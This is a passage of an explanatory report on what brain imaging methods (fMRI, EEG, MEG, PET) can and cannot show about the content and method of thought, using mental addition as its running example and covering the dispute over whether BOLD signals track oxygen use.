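# What Brain Imaging Can and Cannot Reveal About Thought

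## Background: activity, content and method

Brain imaging techniques measure activity in a living brain, mostly from outside the skull. The best known is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygenation across the brain. Others measure the electrical and magnetic fields that nerve cells produce, or the sugar and oxygen that brain tissue uses. All of these are physical traces of thinking, and researchers have to infer the thinking from them. How much they can infer depends on what they want to know about it.

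### Three questions about one sum

Suppose someone lies in a scanner and works out 36 + 59 in their head. An observer might want to know whether the person is calculating or daydreaming, which is a question about activity, or whether a given kind of thinking is going on. The observer might also want to know which numbers the person has in mind. This is a question about content, or what a thought is about, which could be a sum or a dog in a bath. Finally, the observer might want to know how the person gets to 95. This is a question about method, the sequence of operations by which a brain, or any other system, gets from its input to its output. Computer scientists call this an algorithm.

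An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone who holds 36 and 59 in mind because they are part of a phone number isn't calculating. Someone who is adding 47 and 28 is calculating with different numbers, and quite possibly by the same method. And two people who both say "95" may have got there by different routes, of which there are plenty:

| Method | Steps for 36 + 59 |
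|---|---|
| Carrying a digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so keep the 5 and carry the 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9; the answer is 95 |
| Tens first | 30 + 50 = 80; 6 + 9 = 15; 80 + 15 = 95 |
| Rounding and correcting | 36 + 60 = 96; 96 − 1 = 95 |
| Stopping at a round number | 59 + 1 = 60; 60 + 35 = 95 |
| Estimating and correcting | The answer is somewhere in the nineties; 6 + 9 ends in a 5; so it is 95 |
| Counting | Start at 59 and count up 36 |
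| Recalling a fact | Remember that 36 + 59 is 95 |

People add two-digit numbers in different ways. Ashkenazi and Najjar (2018), in *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, gave 48 students in Jerusalem 48 two-digit sums each and asked after every one, "How did you solve the problem?" The experimenter sorted the replies into 13 kinds. The most common method, used in 56% of all trials, was to add the units, add the tens and combine the results. Some students pictured the sum written out vertically, as on paper (16% of trials among students with high anxiety about mathematics, 6% among the rest). Others rounded one or both numbers and then corrected for it. Students almost never recalled the whole answer from memory (0.2% of trials in the anxious group and none in the other).

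The choice of method also depended on the problem. When the units added up to less than ten, both groups used the common method about 74% of the time. When the units produced a carry, that fell to 50% in the calmer group and 27% in the anxious one. Carrying also slowed both groups, from about 5 seconds to 7 for the calmer students and from 7 to 11 for the anxious ones. Every answer in the experiment was above 100, so 36 + 59 is a little easier than the problems these students faced, and the percentages may not apply to it exactly. Such variety seems to be normal. *Looking into the Calculating Mind*, a 2025 review of eye-tracking research on arithmetic, reports that people of all ages use a range of methods on problems of every level of difficulty.

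Some of the 13 kinds are very similar. In one, a person adds the tens and then the units, and in another, the units and then the tens. Both start with the same four digits and produce the same total, so they differ only in the order of two steps. A full account of a person's method would have to get that order right.

### Marr's three levels

The standard account of these distinctions comes from *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), the opening chapter of a book on vision. David Marr had earlier developed a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, but came to feel that even if the theory was correct, it explained rather little about how animals control their movements. He proposed that understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels. He illustrates them with a supermarket cash register, but 36 + 59 works just as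 well as an example.

The top level describes what the machine computes and why. Addition, for example, takes both (36, 59) and (59, 36) to 95. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect from a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and returning an item should cancel its price. The total should be the same whatever the order of the goods, and whether shoppers pay for them together or in two piles. Marr points out that, by a mathematical theorem, these conditions define addition. The description at this level doesn't depend on how anyone writes the numbers or carries out the sum.

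The middle level is the representation and the algorithm. A representation is a system of symbols for the quantities. Thirty-six, for example, is 36 in everyday numerals, XXXVI in Roman numerals and 100100 in binary, which most computers use internally. The choice of representation affects the steps of the calculation. Adding 36 and 59 in everyday numerals requires a carry out of the units column, whereas in binary (100100 + 111011 = 1011111) the only carry is out of the leftmost column. Different algorithms can also use the same representation, as the table of methods shows. Method, as defined above, belongs to this middle level.

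The lowest level consists of the physical parts. A child who adds from right to left and carries the 1 may be following the same algorithm as the cash register, though one runs on nerve cells and the other on wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a machine, built entirely from a children's construction set, that played tic-tac-toe by a standard unbeatable procedure.

(The number three isn't sacred. A working paper of a few years earlier, Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had four levels, with a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms before realising those mechanisms in hardware.)

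The levels constrain one another only loosely. The spoken answer "95" shows, at the top level, that the person has added correctly, but it is compatible with every row of the table. To find out which algorithm a person used without asking them, Marr suggested looking at behaviour under strain, because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways. Someone who carries digits and forgets the carry will say 85, while someone who rounds 59 up to 60 and forgets to correct will say 96. An answer of 96 doesn't prove that the person rounded, since someone who believes that 6 + 9 is 16 will also say it, but a long run of errors and response times can narrow the options.

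Researchers have found evidence about the brain's methods without using brain scans. Marr and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for the same computation, matching the images from the left and right eyes. Perception experiments ruled out the first as the brain's own algorithm and favoured the second as roughly right. In arithmetic, *Decade effects in mental addition* (Neth and Payne, 2025) describes earlier research on Chinese abacus experts who calculate without an abacus. The experts' solution times depended on the number of steps the sum would take on a real abacus, and their mistakes looked like misplaced beads.

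### Neurons, regions and voxels

The parts of the brain that matter most here are its neurons. A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other neurons and, when those signals excite it enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse called an action potential, or spike. A synapse is the junction where a spike in one neuron makes the next more or less likely to spike. One neuron can form up to about 10,000 connections with others, according to *Emerging memristive neurons for neuromorphic computing and sensing*. A brain region is a much larger stretch of tissue that contains circuits of neurons. Anatomists mark off regions by their position or by the look and arrangement of their cells.

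Textbooks and papers usually put the number of neurons in a human brain at 86 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* places about 16 billion of these in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men. A later group used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Counts for the nine brains range from about 62 to 95 billion, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap between the two groups. "Under a hundred billion" is precise enough for this report.

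An fMRI scanner measures small blocks of tissue called voxels rather than individual neurons. A voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, is the smallest block that a scan measures separately, and is usually one to three millimetres across. Published figures for the number of cells in a voxel differ widely. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* gives a total of 1 to 2 million neurons and other cells for a voxel of about a cubic millimetre. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* gives 16,000 to 24,000 neurons for a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres, plus twice as many glia, the brain's supporting cells.

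The lower figure is much more believable because a direct count supports it. For *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues cut a cubic millimetre of human cortex into more than 5,000 slices, imaged them with an electron microscope and reconstructed the tissue by computer. They found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Glia outnumbered neurons two to one, which leaves fewer than 20,000 neurons. The tissue was a single sample from one woman with epilepsy, and cell density may differ elsewhere in the cortex, but the sample would have to be very unusual for the count to be wrong by a factor of twenty.

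Some of the confusion about how many neurons a voxel holds comes from differences in voxel size. A voxel three millimetres across has a volume of 27 cubic millimetres, so at the same density it would hold around half a million neurons and about 1.5 million cells in all. This total is roughly in line with the "million or so brain cells" given in Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. As a rule of thumb, the smallest common voxels hold under 20,000 neurons and the largest about half a million.

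### Correlation, cause and ground truth

Suppose a brain region becomes more active whenever volunteers do sums like 36 + 59, so that its activity correlates with adding. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, asks whether the activation of an area means that it is truly involved in the task. The region may do the adding, but people who add are also reading digits, making an effort and getting ready to speak, and the region may be involved in any of those.

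A causal claim is stronger. It implies that changing the region's activity would change the adding. To test it, researchers have to interfere with the region or find patients in whom illness or injury has already done so. A lesion is the removal or disabling of part of the brain. If people with a lesion in this region can no longer add, then the region contributes something that adding needs. That contribution may not be the calculation itself, just as unplugging a cash register stops it adding even though the plug does no arithmetic.

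Researchers can test a method of investigation against ground truth, which is an independent record of the right answer. Ground truth for the content of a thought is easy to get as long as the person does the agreed task, because the experimenter chose the sum and put it on the screen. If the person's mind wanders, the only record is their self-report, what they say about it afterwards. There is no independent record of the method of calculation, even when they do the task. Ashkenazi and Najjar's percentages are based on what students said they did. The students' response times are consistent with those reports, since carries slowed them down, but carries would slow down almost any method that works digit by digit.

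In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) regard the lack of ground truth as a serious obstacle for neuroscience, because without it nobody can tell whether a method of analysing brain data gives correct answers. They therefore tried such methods on a machine that people already understand, the processor chip used in some early home computers and video games. Engineers can describe this chip at every scale, from its overall logic down to single transistors.

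### Predicting a thought and explaining it

To predict a thought is to say correctly, from some evidence, what it is or what it will lead to. A friend who sees "36 + 59" on the screen can predict that the person in the scanner will say 95. The prediction will nearly always be right, even if the friend has no idea how the person does the sum. Much the same can be true of a decoder, a statistical model that predicts a stimulus or a thought from brain activity. If it correctly outputs "36 and 59", it has identified the content, but that output doesn't show whether the person carried a digit or rounded.

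Explaining the thought would mean saying how the brain gets from the question to the answer, and there is more than one standard for such an explanation. Marr's standard was that people who really understood how the brain does something should be able to program a computer to do it. Physiologists had found cells in the visual cortex that responded to the sight of a hand, but Marr remarked that the discovery had not enabled anyone to program a hand-detector. Marr also wanted to know why a system computes what it does, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

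Jonas and Kording discuss another standard, by which researchers understand a brain region when they can describe its inputs, its outputs and the transformation between them so accurately that an artificial part could replace it. A description can meet this demanding standard without showing the method the region uses. For example, a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers could replace whatever part of the brain adds them, but it would contain nothing about carrying. Explaining the method also requires describing the steps between input and output.

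### Artificial neural networks

An artificial neural network is a computer program made up of many simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. The unit passes the resulting number, called its activation, to further units. A training procedure runs the network on many examples, adjusting the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. Programmers write this procedure, but not the method that the trained network ends up using. When a language model correctly answers 36 + 59, it therefore makes sense to ask how it got 95, just as it would with a person.

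The evidence starts with what blood-flow, electrical and metabolic measurements record. It then covers comparisons between tasks; decoding what people see, hear or imagine; whether the brain uses what researchers can decode; and unprompted thought. The last topics are tests of the same methods on systems that people can check, artificial networks as models of the brain, and studies of artificial networks themselves, where researchers can read and change every activation.

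## What blood flow, electrical and metabolic measurements record

An fMRI scanner detects changes in blood, which are several steps removed from the firing of neurons. Each step adds some delay or blurring, and researchers are now arguing about how reliable one of them is.

### From neurons to the BOLD signal

When someone starts working out 36 + 59, neurons in parts of the brain become more active. Spikes reach synapses and open channels in the receiving neurons, and charged atoms flow through. Pumping these atoms back takes energy. The neurons get most of it by burning glucose with oxygen, and both come from the blood. Synaptic activity uses more of this energy than spikes do.

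Neurons and glia in active brain tissue release chemicals that relax the muscle in the walls of small arteries. The arteries widen within about a second, and more blood flows in. This link between neural activity and blood flow is called neurovascular coupling.

When a patch of cortex becomes more active, the blood leaving it usually carries more oxygen than before, because blood flow rises by a larger percentage than oxygen use. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured both in 40 people doing mental arithmetic. Where the fMRI signal rose, flow increased by 6.5% on average and oxygen use by only 3.1%. The volunteers' brain tissue typically extracted about 39% of the oxygen that reached it. With those two increases, the share drops to just under 38% (39 × 1.031 ÷ 1.065), so each millilitre of blood leaves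 with slightly more oxygen even though the tissue uses more in total.

The scanner can detect this because haemoglobin, the iron-rich protein that carries oxygen in the blood, disturbs the magnetic field around it once it has given up its oxygen. The Scientist's *Demystifying BOLD fMRI Data* explains that this disturbance makes nearby protons spin out of step with one another more quickly. The scanner's signal comes from these protons and fades as they fall out of step. When fresh blood flows in and the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin drops, the signal lasts longer and that part of the image gets brighter. Most fMRI studies measure this blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

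The change in brightness is tiny, averaging 0.37% in the arithmetic task, so experimenters have to repeat a task many times and average the results. The change is also slow. Logothetis, Pauls and colleagues (2001), in *Neurophysiological investigation of the basis of the fMRI signal*, found that BOLD in monkeys began to rise about 2 seconds after the neurons responded and took roughly another 7 seconds to level off. The calmer students in Ashkenazi and Najjar's experiment needed only about 5 seconds for a sum without a carry. Someone that fast could finish the sum before the BOLD response to its first step had peaked, and the responses to the separate steps would overlap.

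BOLD does better on spatial resolution. Epp and colleagues used voxels three millimetres across, which is typical, and scanners can use voxels well under a millimetre across. But smaller voxels don't guarantee a more accurate location, because oxygen-rich blood drains from active tissue into larger veins and can brighten voxels some distance from the neurons responsible.

### Which electrical activity BOLD follows

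During fMRI's first decade, researchers knew that the BOLD signal rose when neurons became more active, but not whether this reflected the neurons sending out more spikes or receiving more input. Finding out required recording from neurons while scanning the same tissue. This is hard because the scanner's rapidly changing magnetic fields induce currents in any nearby wire, and these currents swamp the recording.

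Logothetis and colleagues built electrodes and circuits that cancelled out the interference. They placed an electrode in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, in ten anaesthetised monkeys. The monkeys' eyes were open, and a rotating chequerboard pattern appeared in front of them for 4 to 24 seconds. The team then split each recording by frequency. The fast part, from 300 to 1,500 cycles per second, comes mostly from the spikes of neurons close to the electrode, which are the tissue's output. The slower part, from 40 to 130 cycles per second, belongs to the local field potential, a voltage that reflects mainly synaptic currents within a few millimetres of the electrode, and so the tissue's input and internal processing.

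Both parts predicted the BOLD signal, but the local field potential did so better, accounting on average for 52% of its variation, compared with 45% for spikes. The gap is modest, and field potentials might predict the scan better only because they gather signals from a wider area. The team tested this outside the scanner by adding up spikes from a grid of electrodes, and the sum still didn't reproduce the sustained field potential.

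The more convincing evidence comes from about a quarter of the recording sites, where spiking jumped when the pattern appeared and fell back to its starting level within 2 to 4 seconds. The field potential and BOLD both stayed high for as long as the pattern was there. The team never found a site where spiking followed BOLD and the field potential didn't. In a later review, Logothetis described the persistence of BOLD after spiking had fallen back as the decisive finding, more important than the difference in correlations.

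BOLD partly reflects spikes. In most tissue, input and output rise and fall together, and Logothetis and Wandell (2004) describe BOLD as measuring a mix of spikes and the continuous voltage changes across neurons' membranes. But a region can brighten because it is receiving many signals from elsewhere, even if it passes few of them on. A region that brightens during addition may be receiving signals about a calculation done elsewhere.

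In the monkey recordings, the electrical responses stood out from background noise at least ten times as clearly as the BOLD responses did. A weak neural response can therefore fail to show up on a brain map, so a blank area is poor evidence that nothing happened there.

### Electrical and magnetic fields outside the head

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity directly rather than through changes in blood flow. Electrodes on the scalp detect voltages of a few tens of millionths of a volt, produced by currents in the brain. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields from the same currents. These fields are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's, so the equipment must be in a shielded room.

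Most of what EEG and MEG record comes from pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex. These cells are long and stand side by side, roughly at right angles to the cortical surface. When a synapse lets current in at one end of a cell, the current leaves further along, and the cell briefly acts like a tiny battery. One cell's field is far too weak to detect from outside the head, but when tens of thousands of neighbouring cells receive input at about the same time, their fields point in the same direction and add up. Spikes contribute much less because they last only about a thousandth of a second and seldom coincide closely enough to sum. EEG and MEG, like BOLD, therefore mostly reflect synaptic activity.

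The great advantage of EEG and MEG is that they can track changes in brain activity from one millisecond to the next, because electric and magnetic fields reach the sensors with negligible delay. If a person's brain activity changed when they carried the one while adding 36 and 59, and enough neurons were active in sync, EEG could register the change as it happened.

Working out where the change happened is much harder. Suppose a researcher has 300 sensors and wants to estimate the strength of the current at 10,000 places in the cortex. The researcher can use physics to calculate the readings that any pattern of currents would produce, but this gives only 300 equations, one for each sensor, for 10,000 unknowns. At least 9,700 independent patterns of current would produce readings of zero at all 300 sensors, and the researcher could add any mixture of them to a proposed solution without changing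 how well it fits the data.

More sensors would help only up to a point. Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853 that different arrangements of current inside a conductor can produce identical fields everywhere outside it. For example, two neighbouring patches of cortex on opposite walls of a fold have currents that point in opposite directions. If both patches are equally active, their fields largely cancel, and sensors outside the head detect little of their activity.

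To get a single answer, researchers have to add assumptions. They may assume that only a few small patches are active, or that the currents lie in the cortex and are as weak as the data allow. Good assumptions can reduce the error to about a centimetre, sometimes less, but a different assumption may change the estimated location. MEG is modestly better at locating sources because the skull smears out voltages but hardly affects magnetic fields. However, MEG largely misses currents that point straight out towards the skull, which EEG can detect. Neither method detects activity deep in the brain well.

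### Tracing sugar, water and oxygen

Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a substance through the body by making it slightly radioactive. A volunteer receives a tracer, such as glucose with a radioactive atom attached. When one of these atoms decays, it releases a positron, which soon meets an electron. Both disappear, producing two gamma rays that travel in almost exactly opposite directions. Two detectors in a ring around the head register the pair, so the decay must have happened near the line between them. A computer combines millions of these lines into a map of where the tracer is.

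What a PET map shows depends on the tracer. Radioactive water travels with the blood and so measures blood flow. Radioactive oxygen, which volunteers inhale, shows how much oxygen the tissue extracts. Carbon monoxide made with radioactive oxygen stays in the blood and so measures blood volume. Epp and colleagues call PET with these three tracers the gold standard for measuring blood flow and oxygen use. But the radioactive oxygen loses half its radioactivity every two minutes, so a hospital needs a particle accelerator on site to make it. Volunteers also have to accept radiation and a tube in an artery.

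Radioactive glucose, usually in the form of fluorodeoxyglucose, is a longer-lasting tracer. Cells take it in much as they take in ordinary glucose, but they can't finish breaking it down, so it gets trapped inside them. After half an hour or more, the tissue that has used the most glucose contains the most tracer. This measures fuel use directly, without assumptions about blood oxygenation. But the scan combines everything the person did while the tracer built up, so ten minutes of adding and twenty of daydreaming would be mixed together in one image.

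Functional PET, a more recent technique, partly solves this problem. Researchers drip the tracer into a vein throughout the scan instead of giving it all at once. The tracer accumulates steadily in the brain, and faster in any region that starts using more sugar. By measuring changes in this rate, researchers can compare several tasks, or a task and rest, within one session. The first studies used blocks of several minutes, and newer ones have divided the scan into frames of a few seconds. These short frames are noisy, so researchers still have to combine many of them to see the effect of a task.

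The table compares these techniques with electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain. The figures are typical rather than the best on record, and those for how far away an implanted electrode can detect signals come from Logothetis.

| Technique | What it records | Resolution in time | Resolution in space | Coverage | Invasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD fMRI | Changes in blood oxygenation | Several seconds | 1–3 mm | Whole brain | None |
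| EEG and MEG | Summed synaptic currents | Milliseconds | About 1 cm or worse, depending on assumptions | Mainly the cortex | None |
| PET | Blood flow, or use of oxygen or glucose | About a minute (water); half an hour or more (standard glucose scan); seconds to minutes (functional PET) | About 5 mm | Whole brain | Radioactive tracer; sometimes blood samples from an artery |
| Implanted electrodes | Spikes and local field potentials | Milliseconds or less | 0.1–0.3 mm for spikes; 0.5–3 mm for field potentials | Only the tissue around each contact | Brain surgery |

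Combining techniques can compensate for some of these weaknesses. Researchers can record EEG inside an MRI scanner and use fMRI to suggest where an EEG response originates. But EEG tracks electrical currents and fMRI tracks changes in blood flow and oxygenation, so they can disagree even when both are working correctly.

### When BOLD and oxygen use disagree

BOLD depends on the balance between blood flow and oxygen use, so a voxel can in principle use more oxygen and still get darker, if its blood flow doesn't rise enough. A formula that physiologists call the Davis model describes the balance:

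BOLD change = *M* × [1 − (flow ratio)^(*α* − *β*) × (oxygen ratio)^*β*]

Each ratio is the value during a task divided by the value before it. *M* is the largest possible signal change, which would occur if all the haemoglobin carried oxygen. The exponent *α* relates the volume of blood to its flow, and *β* reflects the anatomy of the small vessels. Epp and colleagues took values from earlier research: 5.5% for *M*, 0.23 for *α* and 1.3 for *β*. For small changes, the formula then reduces to roughly

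BOLD change ≈ 0.055 × (1.07 × flow change − 1.3 × oxygen change)

with every change in per cent. If oxygen use rises by 3% and flow by 6%, the signal goes up by about 0.14%. If oxygen use rises by the same 3% and flow also rises by just 3%, the signal goes down by about 0.04%. Someone who saw only the BOLD signal would conclude that the tissue had become more active in one case and less active in the other.

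Researchers agree that this could happen but dispute how often it does. Epp and colleagues gave their 40 volunteers number puzzles such as "33, 38, 48, ?", where the gaps grow by 5 and the answer is 63. For comparison, the volunteers looked at rows of letters and pressed a button to show whether the first was a vowel. Thirty also recalled events from their own lives and rested.

Besides recording the ordinary BOLD signal, the team measured blood flow by magnetically labelling water in the blood flowing to the brain, and blood volume by injecting a contrast agent. Another type of scan measured how fast deoxygenated haemoglobin made the signal decay. The team used the decay rate and blood volume to estimate the fraction of oxygen that the tissue extracted from the blood. They then multiplied this fraction by blood flow and the oxygen content of arterial blood to calculate the tissue's oxygen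 use.

On average, voxels with a positive BOLD response fit the textbook account, but in voxels with a negative response, the signal fell by 0.26% during the puzzles while neither blood flow nor oxygen use fell noticeably. The team then classified each voxel individually, calling it discordant if its BOLD signal and oxygen use changed in opposite directions. By this criterion, about 40% of all voxels with a significant BOLD change were discordant, including 31% of those with a positive response and 66% of those with a negative one.

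In some voxels, the BOLD signal rose when people recalled their past and fell when they did the puzzles. Many of these voxels lie in the default mode network, a set of regions whose BOLD signal tends to fall during demanding tasks. During recollection, the signal in these voxels rose by 0.32% and oxygen use by 3.5%. During the puzzles, the signal fell by 0.29%, which would normally suggest that the tissue had become less active, but oxygen use rose by 1.7%. Because both sets of measurements come from the same voxels, a peculiarity of their blood vessels that distorts every measurement can't explain the result.

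Epp and colleagues found that, at baseline, discordant tissue extracted a slightly smaller fraction of the oxygen in its blood than concordant tissue did. They suggest that when it needed more oxygen, it could therefore extract a larger fraction without an increase in blood flow. In announcing the study, the Technical University of Munich (2025) looked forward to replacing maps that depend on assumptions about blood flow with maps of the brain's oxygen consumption.

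Noise is a serious problem for those maps. To call a voxel discordant, the team required a statistically significant change in BOLD, but for oxygen use they considered only the direction of the median change across people. If the measurements are noisy and the median is close to zero, its direction may be little better than chance. Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated how much apparent discordance noise can create.

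If oxygen use really rose by 3% in every voxel with a positive BOLD response, no voxel would be truly discordant. But if measurements from different people scattered around that 3% with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the median of 40 people would have a standard error of about 6 points. The median would then fall below zero in about 31% of voxels, and an analyst who looked only at its direction would call them discordant. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the figure would be about 6%. These numbers are illustrative, but the percentage of discordant voxels is hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the oxygen measurements are.

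Errors in measured blood flow could also cause positive responses to be misclassified. For the voxel-by-voxel analysis, the team estimated the change in signal decay from the BOLD data because a direct measurement was too noisy. With their average values, a BOLD rise of 0.37% translates into a fall of about 2.3% in the fraction of oxygen extracted, leaving aside any change in blood volume. Oxygen use is this fraction multiplied by flow, so the calculated value increases only if measured flow rises by more than about 2.4%. The average rise in flow was 6.5%, so underestimating it by just over 4 percentage points would make a typical concordant voxel appear discordant.

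A 2026 reanalysis, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, puts these doubts to the test on data from 38 of the volunteers. It classifies a voxel only if the change in oxygen use is itself statistically significant across the group. By that standard, 77.2% of voxels were impossible to classify. Another 17.4% were concordant and 5.4% discordant, and nearly all the discordant ones had negative BOLD responses. (Among voxels that could be classified at all, then, roughly a quarter were discordant, which is a good deal less than 40% but not negligible.)

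The journal eLife published the reanalysis with comments from two reviewers. One calls it a direct statistical refutation of widespread sign reversal, but objects to how it treats the unclassifiable voxels. Oxygen use in those voxels may have changed too little for the study to detect, or not at all. If BOLD really rose in tissue whose oxygen use stayed the same, that would be an interesting discovery, and it wouldn't support the claim that BOLD and oxygen use mostly agree. The same reviewer cites a separate 2026 commentary in Nature Neuroscience, by Chen and colleagues, as one of the first published responses.

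The other reviewer has more technical reservations. The reanalysis selected voxels by a different statistical method from the original, which may have left it with fewer discordant ones. It also calculated oxygen use differently. Epp and colleagues had chosen their calculation to limit the build-up of errors, so the change may have added noise, which would help explain why the reanalysis found most voxels too noisy to classify. The reviewer also doubts the original measurements, because the contrast agent shows the volume of blood in all vessels, including arteries, whereas BOLD depends mainly on veins and capillaries. In a voxel with a lot of arterial blood, this could make oxygen extraction look too low. The manuscript that eLife published was written before these reviews, so it doesn't respond to them.

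In their original paper, Epp and colleagues had anticipated some of the criticism. They repeated the puzzles with ten new people, this time with matching voxel sizes for BOLD and blood flow, and again classified 40% of voxels as discordant. That doesn't answer the argument about noise, since the same noisy method with fewer people should also produce many false reversals. They also ran a better check, which included only voxels with a significant change in flow or oxygen use and without unusually large contributions from blood vessels. Among these, 11% to 29% of positive responses and 68% to 78% of negative responses were still discordant.

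The figure of 40% probably overestimates how often BOLD and oxygen use truly diverge. For positive responses, the evidence for widespread reversal looks weak: the averages go the way textbooks predict, the reanalysis found almost no reliable exceptions, and noise could account for much of the rest. For negative responses, Epp and colleagues found that 66% of voxels were discordant, and random noise alone can push that share towards 50% but not past it. An error that shifted all the oxygen measurements upwards could explain the excess, but so could real discordance, and nearly all of the few discordant voxels that survived the reanalysis had negative responses. If a region's BOLD signal rises during mental arithmetic, the region is probably using more energy, but a fall in the signal is much weaker evidence that it is using less.

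### Signals that stay mixed together

Even a perfect map of oxygen use would not show what the neurons were using the oxygen for. Some neurons excite the cells they connect to and others inhibit them, and both kinds of synapse use energy. Logothetis points out that if excitation and inhibition in a region increase together and cancel out, the region's BOLD signal can rise even if its output doesn't change.

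Inhibition also has no distinct signature of its own. In one of the cat's hearing centres, inhibition raises energy use even though the neurons there spike less. In the visual cortex of monkeys, however, negative BOLD responses have coincided with reduced spiking. Logothetis attributes the difference to the several ways a circuit can reduce its neurons' spiking. A circuit that cuts off incoming signals early has less activity to fuel, while one that lets the signals in and then blocks the output still uses most of the energy.

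PET also can't separate excitation from inhibition, because a map of glucose use adds together the activity of excitatory and inhibitory synapses. EEG has a similar limitation. Excitation at the outer end of a pyramidal neuron makes current flow into the cell there and out lower down. Inhibition near the cell body, at the inner end, can make current flow around the same loop in the same direction. The voltage at the scalp may be identical, although excitation makes the neuron more likely to spike and inhibition makes it less likely.

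BOLD also mixes activity within a voxel, giving a single number for as many as half a million neurons. Ten thousand neurons that each increase their activity a little can produce the same number as a thousand that each increase it a lot. Suppose that half the neurons in a voxel became active when a sum needed a carry and the other half when it didn't. The voxel would be equally bright for 36 + 59 and 36 + 52. The pattern across voxels would differ between the two sums only if some voxels had more of one group and others had more of the other.

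The problem is worst when only a small group of neurons performs the task. The brain also releases chemicals that adjust the sensitivity of large populations of neurons at once, for example when a person becomes more alert or pays closer attention. Logothetis calls this neuromodulation and warns that its effect on blood flow may mask the small group's contribution. Sums with a carry are harder and usually demand more concentration, so a region that brightens during them might be doing the carrying, or the brightening might only reflect greater alertness.

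Some of what fMRI records may not originate in neurons. Researchers often treat regions whose BOLD signals rise and fall together while people lie at rest as connected networks. Guilbert, Légaré and colleagues (2022), in *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks*, describe experiments suggesting that purely vascular signals, or others with a bodily rather than a neural cause, can reproduce the typical networks. Signals from regions that share a blood supply may fluctuate together largely because of that supply rather than because of neural activity.

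Better scanners will help with some of this, but Logothetis argues that the main limits on fMRI come from the brain's circuits, not the machinery. Excitatory and inhibitory neurons sit side by side, and most of their connections are with other cells in the cortex, in feedback loops. The finest voxels that Logothetis expected to become routine measure 0.3 by 0.3 millimetres in a slice about 2 millimetres thick. At the density that Shapson-Coe and colleagues found, each would still contain roughly 3,000 neurons, some excitatory and some inhibitory.

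## Comparing tasks: which regions respond to which kinds of thought

To find which regions respond to a kind of thought, researchers compare scans taken during two tasks. A single scan can't show which regions someone uses to add 36 and 59, because the whole brain uses energy all the time and the person is also seeing digits, lying still and listening to a noisy scanner. Researchers therefore choose one task that includes the kind of thought they want to study and a control task that, ideally, includes everything else. Then they subtract one set of measurements from the other, voxel by voxel.

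### The subtraction design

The best-known early example is *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing* (Petersen, Fox and colleagues, 1988), which used PET to measure blood flow while healthy volunteers processed single nouns, either printed or spoken. There were four conditions, and each was meant to add something to the one before.

| What the volunteer did | What this added |
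|---|---|
| Looked at a point on a screen | (baseline) |
| Looked at the point while nouns appeared or played | Perceiving words |
| Repeated each noun aloud | Speaking |
| Said a verb that went with each noun, such as "eat" for "cake" | Thinking about meaning and choosing a word |

The team subtracted the brain activity in each condition from the activity in the next. According to *A review and synthesis of the first 20 years*, a survey of imaging research on language, they linked printed words to part of the left visual cortex, spoken words to the area where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, and speaking to motor regions. They linked finding a verb to parts of the frontal lobe and to the anterior cingulate, on the brain's inner surface.

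Petersen and colleagues also proposed that signals travel between these areas along several parallel routes as the brain processes a word. The subtractions alone couldn't establish this, because a PET map of blood flow pools about a minute of activity and doesn't show which region became active first.

Subtraction works only if an extra mental step doesn't change the others, an assumption psychologists call pure insertion. Suppose reading a sum produces activity *R*, speaking produces *S*, and adding produces *A*. If adding doesn't change reading or speaking, the difference between the scans with and without adding is (*R* + *S* + *A*) − (*R* + *S*) = *A*. But if people read the digits more carefully when they have to add them, reading produces *R* + *d*, and the difference is *A* + *d*, with no way to separate *A* from *d* using the scans.

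Poldrack and Yarkoni (2015), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, think the assumption is false in many, perhaps most, cases. Even comparing watching pictures with pressing a button for each new picture doesn't isolate the button press, because people who have to respond also watch more attentively. Gradually increasing one part of a task has the same weakness. If researchers give people more and more items to remember, some will get discouraged, and the scans will reflect the discouragement as well as the memory.

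A researcher might try to isolate the brain activity involved in carrying a digit by subtracting scans of 36 + 52, which needs no carry, from scans of 36 + 59. But the students in Ashkenazi and Najjar's study took longer over sums with a carry. BOLD responses add up over time, so any region that is active throughout a sum will look more active during the longer one. Worse, many of the students switched to a different method when a sum needed a carry. For them, the difference between the scans would also reflect the change of method, so it would not isolate carrying.

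### Which maps are reliable

Even so, some comparisons give much the same map in one laboratory after another.

| Kind of thought | Typical comparison | Main location | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing faces | Faces minus other objects | Fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe | Very strong; visible in most individuals |
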